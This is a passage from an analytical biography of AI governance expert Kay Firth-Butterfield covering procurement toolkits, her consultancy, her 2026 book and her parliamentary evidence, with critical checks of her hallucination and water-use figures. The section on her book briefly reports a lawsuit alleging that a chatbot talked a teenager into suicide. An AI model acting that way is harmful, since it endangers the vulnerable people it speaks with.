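The main objection to soft governance is that using these tools is voluntary and nobody is punished for using them badly. Governments have increasingly acted on this objection. Sanchez-Graells records in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* that a United Nations working group found states were moving from voluntary guidelines to binding laws such as the EU's AI Act.

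Guidance also depends on the skill of the person following it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024), a study of the guidance available to British local government, found that councils needed more help from central government to apply it. It also found that the documents used many different terms for benefit to society. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024), which examines the Forum's toolkit alongside Canada's rules, points out that such lists require value judgements that amount to policy decisions, such as how much bias is acceptable. Procurement officers usually lack the authority or training to make these decisions.

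The objection also concerns who wrote the tools. Employees of Deloitte and Splunk, which both sell to governments, were among the lead authors of the procurement toolkit. Its examples of good practice include three from Google Cloud and a data framework from Deloitte. The toolkit does warn that poor buying can "entrench the market power of large businesses", and one of its ten guidelines is about fair competition. But it also suggests that bidders supply examples of past projects with client references, which a large consultancy can do far more easily than a start-up.

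Certification raises a similar problem. The 2022 paper suggests it for high-risk systems and gives examples from the IEEE and the Responsible AI Institute. Firth-Butterfield had ties to both. The paper does warn that certificates could harm competition if small suppliers can't get them, and in 2021 she complained that there was "no way of being certified to certify".

She defended soft governance on the grounds that guidance can be used before a law exists and doesn't rule out a law later. The law firm Gowling WLG made a commercial version of this case in *AI procurement toolkit published by the World Economic Forum* (2020), arguing that companies that act ethically now are the most likely to comply with later rules. She also argued that most companies mean well and go wrong because they do not understand the technology. She feared that many were being told to "go out and get AI" without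 knowing what they were buying. In 2021 she added that boards often lacked technologists, that chief executives left AI to their technical staff, and that people with the right skills were hard to find.

The Indian patent office's case fits her account well, because the office gained nothing from an undefined accuracy target and a good checklist could have prevented the mistake. Guidance is much less useful against a company that understands the harm and profits from it. Her first job in the field was an early sign of this limit. By her account, business leaders kept her out of meetings, and a better explanation of AI would not necessarily have got her in.

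## Good Tech Advisory, a book and public positions since 2023

After leaving the Forum's staff in April 2023, Firth-Butterfield ran a new non-profit in its network and started her own consultancy within the year. Since then she has asked more of governments than she did at the Forum. By January 2026 she wanted Britain to have an AI law, a regulator and an ombudsman.

### The Centre for Trustworthy Technology

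The non-profit was the Centre for Trustworthy Technology. Deloitte (2023) announced from Austin on 17 January that it would be a founding sponsor, with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and the World Economic Forum announced the launch a day later. The 2020 date that has circulated online for her post at the Centre therefore can't be right.

Deloitte took a seat on the Centre's board and said the Centre would develop tools and publish research on the responsible use of AI, quantum computing, blockchain and other new technologies. One objection to the Forum's procurement toolkit, that sellers had helped to write advice for buyers, also applies to the Centre.

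TU Wien, which hosted Firth-Butterfield's lecture in Vienna on 27 June 2023, described her in its biography as the Centre's executive director. Les Rencontres Économiques, a French conference, listed her as the Centre's chief executive the same year, probably referring to the same job. She can't have stayed long, since she was running her own firm by early 2024. Her later biographies from Doughty Street, New America and the OECD omit the Centre.

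The Vienna slides, *Why does AI need to be Trustworthy and the axis of power*, consist mostly of questions, several of them about generative AI. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, had argued that technology companies should be the ones to make it responsible, and she asked, "In what other industry would government accept such logic?" She also asked whether AI needed a regulator like those for nuclear technology, and whether developers or users should bear the legal burden when it causes harm. She did not answer these questions in the slides, but a nuclear-style regulator would be very different from the toolkits and workbooks she had favoured in 2020.

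### What Good Tech Advisory does

She described her firm to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 January 2026, in *Human rights and the regulation of AI*. (The transcript's header has 2025, but UK Parliament (2026) lists the session under 2026.) Large American companies, start-ups and charities pay her for help with responsible AI, especially if they operate in countries where the rules are changing or don't exist. Many of these clients, such as insurers, banks and retailers, buy AI from others. She also teaches, gives talks and sits on boards.

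Her work with American hospitals is the best-described example. She told Time in early 2024 that many hospitals had no clear rules on how staff could use programs like ChatGPT. She was helping them decide where AI was suitable, including for reading medical images and making diagnoses. She thought letting it type up notes and handle paperwork would give doctors more time for patients. But she also thought that relying on it for a diagnosis under pressure could be dangerous, and that it would be unclear who was liable if the patient died.

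This is her own account of her advice. She named no hospital and described no policy that one had adopted, so it is unclear whether her advice changed anyone's care. She also had breast cancer, diagnosed in 2023, and was grateful that her doctors did not rely too heavily on AI. By 2025 she was cured and writing a paper on how oncologists might use it, according to the IAPP.

### Present roles

The evidence for her current roles comes mostly from short biographies that share much of their wording. Some are out of date. In July 2026, Earth Species Project, a non-profit that uses AI to study animal communication, still described her as the Forum's head of AI, although the heading above that description gave her current job. The dates below show when each biography was online, but don't prove that anyone had checked it.

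- August 2026, on the Forum's author page: senior research fellow at the University of Texas at Austin, associate barrister at Doughty Street Chambers, and bencher of the Inner Temple.
- June 2026, from Responsible AI UK, a research programme: visiting scholar at the University of Notre Dame; fellow at New America, a think-tank, in its work on the future of employment; member of the Polaris Council, which advises the US Government Accountability Office on science and technology; adviser to UNESCO's International Research Centre on AI; and board member of Earth Species Project.
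- 2025, from Doughty Street Chambers: associate fellow of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, and adviser to the reinsurance company Swiss Re.

The Doughty Street biography uses the past tense for her vice-chairmanship of the IEEE initiative and her seat on the Lord Chief Justice's advisory panel on AI and law. New America lists her first degree as a Bachelor of Arts in law and social science from Sussex, which may be why other summaries credit her with a law degree.

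### Honours

Her main honour is a TIME100 Impact Award, which Time gave to four people in February 2024 at a ceremony in Dubai. The other three were Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist; Sougwen Chung, the founder of Studio Scilicet; and Karim Beguir, who co-founded the AI company InstaDeep. The World Governments Summit's *TIME100 Impact Awards AI* (2025) notes that these were the first TIME100 Impact Awards devoted entirely to AI. The summit, which co-hosted the ceremony, dates it to 10 February, but Time dated it to 11 February.

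Firth-Butterfield was the only one of the four whose main work was governance. She told the IAPP that hundreds of people had worked with her and that the award felt like it was for all of them. Her chambers' notice, *Associate Kay Firth-Butterfield wins The Time100 Impact Award*, dates her work in the field from 2011.

According to her biographies, she has also appeared in Forbes's "50 Over 50", in *Who's Who in America* and its "Emerging Innovators" for 2024, and in a New York Times feature on ten women changing leadership.

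### *Coexisting with AI*

Wiley published her book, *Coexisting with AI: Work, Love, and Play in a Changing World*, on 13 January 2026. Wiley describes the 256-page book as a guide for readers with no technical background. That month, she told The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* that she wanted an easy introduction for employees, customers and citizens because so many people were afraid of AI.

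The chapters follow the seven ages of man from Shakespeare's *As You Like It*. The infant's chapter is about small children and draws on her work on smart toys at the Forum. The schoolboy's is about education. She thinks AI can teach people who otherwise have little chance to learn, but points to studies in which using it harmed learning and critical thinking. The lover's chapter covers AI companions. She said, without giving a source, that about 20% of American men have an intimate AI partner, and mentioned a lawsuit alleging that a chatbot talked a teenager into suicide.

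The chapter on the soldier covers autonomous weapons, and the chapter on the justice covers courts, surveillance and human rights. The sixth age fits its subject least well, because Shakespeare's "pantaloon" is a thin old man in slippers and Firth-Butterfield uses his chapter for advice on running a business. The chapter on the last age covers healthcare and what it might be like for a robot to look after you in old age.

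*New book urges leaders to put AI accountability first* (Salmon, 2026) summarises the argument for managers. Firth-Butterfield holds that a company needs more than a statement of principles to make its AI responsible. It also has to decide who answers for a decision when the system fails and how staff can report problems to their superiors. This goes further than her remarks in 2020, when she stressed how much the world's many sets of AI principles had in common.

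Salmon's article contains no criticism and ends with details of where to buy the book. The book seems to have had no independent press reviews. By March 2026 it had two ratings on Goodreads, one of five stars and one of three, and one short review from a reader who would recommend it to students and parents.

### From existing law to a new AI law

In February 2024 Firth-Butterfield told an Inner Temple audience that existing law already covered much of the harm AI could do. Lawyers can recognise discrimination, she said, and can use the same law when an algorithm discriminates. Criminals in Hong Kong had used deepfakes (realistic AI imitations of real people) on a video call to trick a bank employee into handing over $25 million, but the crime was still theft. When a fake President Biden phoned New Hampshire voters to discourage them from voting, the US communications regulator relied on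 a 1991 law. She thought children and vulnerable adults needed better laws.

Two years later she told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that existing human rights rules were "not fit for purpose" for AI. The two statements concern partly different law, so she did not simply reverse herself. A prosecutor can charge a thief whatever tool the thief used, but a job applicant rejected by an AI system may have a good discrimination claim and never learn that a machine was involved. She told the committee that people can't get a remedy unless they know something has harmed them, and she wanted organisations to say when and how they use AI, for example on job application forms.

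She had also become less confident that people would behave well without rules. Days earlier, people had been using Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, to make sexualised images of women and children. She said the episode showed that humanity "does not behave humanely without help from laws and regulations". At the Forum she had argued that most companies mean well and go wrong through ignorance, but that argument doesn't cover users who know what they are asking for.

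She asked for legislation, a regulator and an ombudsman, though she admitted this was "probably clutching at straws". She also suggested that companies publish declarations about their use of AI, like those under Britain's Modern Slavery Act, a law she knew from her work on trafficking. Such declarations would require companies to disclose their practices but not to improve them.

She also proposed compulsory insurance for AI. Insurers would have to price the risks, which she thought might be the fastest way to slow things down while people considered human rights. Insurance could work where claims are common enough to price, but it is less suited to new or very large harms. She may also have a stake in the idea. She told the committee that she worked for insurers, but did not mention her advisory role at Swiss Re, which insures other insurers.

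She firmly opposed making AI a legal person, a topic in her Texas seminar nearly a decade earlier. She said AI is not sentient, can't appear in court and probably can't pay damages. The argument from sentience is weak, because companies aren't sentient either and they are legal persons. The argument about damages is much stronger, because a developer could escape liability if an AI system with no money were held liable instead.

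Baroness Kennedy, a committee member and fellow barrister at Doughty Street, noted that most serious crimes require a guilty mind and asked who is guilty when a chatbot grooms someone to commit one. The session was running out of time, and Firth-Butterfield did not get to answer.

The committee reported on 14 September 2026 that Britain needed an AI bill to protect human rights. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government let the deadline for a reply pass without making any commitment. The committee's recommendation matches what she asked for, but it can't be credited to her alone because the two witnesses beside her also wanted stronger rules.

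### Who should decide on superintelligence

Firth-Butterfield told the IAPP in 2025 that companies such as OpenAI and Google were trying to build superintelligence, which the public had never said it wanted. She said "we the people and our elected governments" should make that decision, rather than commerce.

This position addresses only who should decide. If voters in one country reject superintelligence and their government stops companies there from building it, a company elsewhere still can. She had acknowledged this difficulty in 2024, when she said that no global governance of AI was in sight.

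In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, whose Asilomar principles she had signed, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Her biographies don't mention the letter, so only the list of signatories would show whether she signed it.

### Agents and staff training

Her more immediate worry in 2026 was AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. She told The Innovator that many companies let individual departments create agents, which can "create havoc really quickly" without proper limits. She wanted companies to decide what each agent is for and what it may do. She gave the parliamentary committee the example of Air Canada, which she said had ended up in court for failing to constrain its agents. That case involved a chatbot that gave a passenger wrong information about fares. It shows that a company can be liable for what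 its AI tells customers, but it is little evidence about agents that act by themselves.

Firth-Butterfield recommends staff training for almost every problem with AI at work. When chief executives ask her why employees don't use the AI their companies have bought, she tells them that the employees don't trust AI and don't trust their bosses not to sack them. Training can help employees trust AI, but it can't do much to make them trust their bosses if the company does plan to cut jobs.

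She also thinks companies are wrong to let employees train themselves, because "they don't know what they don't know". She may well be right, but she sells this kind of education, and she told The Innovator that employees would feel more empowered if their companies gave them her book.

### How often AI makes things up

Much of her argument for training concerns hallucinations, the false statements that generative AI presents as fact. If an employee uses AI to write a report and nobody notices an invented figure, another AI tool can later find the report in the company's files and repeat the figure. She told the committee that the same could happen to patient data in the National Health Service.

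She told The Innovator that generative AI hallucinates "up to 60% of the time", and gave the committee the same figure for most foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. Neither time did she say which test the figure came from. It means little without one, because a model that often invents sources for obscure questions may rarely make a mistake when summarising a document it has been given. The figure is also a maximum, while the damage to a company's files depends on the usual rate and on how many errors staff catch.

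She went further and told the committee that hallucinations do not become less frequent however good the models get. Sir Robert Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor, had predicted when he spoke alongside her in 2024 that nobody would be worrying about the problem in two years' time. He was wrong at least about the courts, where in January 2026 her colleagues at the Bar were still often finding invented material in the other side's documents. One had found a deepfaked medical report in a negligence case. The invented material shows that hallucinations still cause trouble, but they could have become rarer while many more lawyers started using AI.

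### The water cost of a prompt

Firth-Butterfield wants people to consider the environmental impact before they use AI. She rejects the argument, made by some European companies, that the supplier is responsible for this impact because the companies only buy the technology. She told The Innovator that each prompt uses about a quarter of a litre of water, plus energy. She repeated the figure in CEO Monthly's *Coexisting With AI*, an interview by her speakers' agency, and said she hoped readers of her book would ask whether each query was worth it.

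She gave no source for the figure, and it looks much too high for an ordinary question. Data centres use water mainly for cooling, by evaporating it. Evaporating a quarter of a litre removes about 0.17 kilowatt-hours of heat, roughly the electricity a 10-watt bulb uses in 17 hours. A short answer to one of her own examples, a teenager asking AI what to wear to school, is very unlikely to use that much. The implied electricity use is lower if her figure includes water used at power stations, but it still seems far too high. A long task or a video would use more than a short answer, so no single figure can describe every prompt.

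### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva Conventions

At the Inner Temple in 2024, Firth-Butterfield said the Geneva Convention could help people decide whether to use lethal autonomous weapons, and whether a human should be "in the loop" (approving each attack) or "on the loop" (supervising and able to step in). In January 2026 she told The Innovator that the world would need a new convention because the current one "does not cover autonomous weapons".

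The two statements are compatible if she meant in 2026 that no rule deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The four Geneva Conventions date from 1949 and don't mention them. But the laws of war, including the duty to spare civilians, apply to any weapon an army uses, so her 2024 statement is more accurate. The case for a new treaty is that these general rules leave too much open, such as how much control a human must keep over each attack.

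She told CEO Monthly that she also feared the police would use military-grade autonomous weapons, a fear she had voiced after the Asilomar conference in 2017. The Geneva Conventions would be little help because they apply to armed conflict, not ordinary policing.
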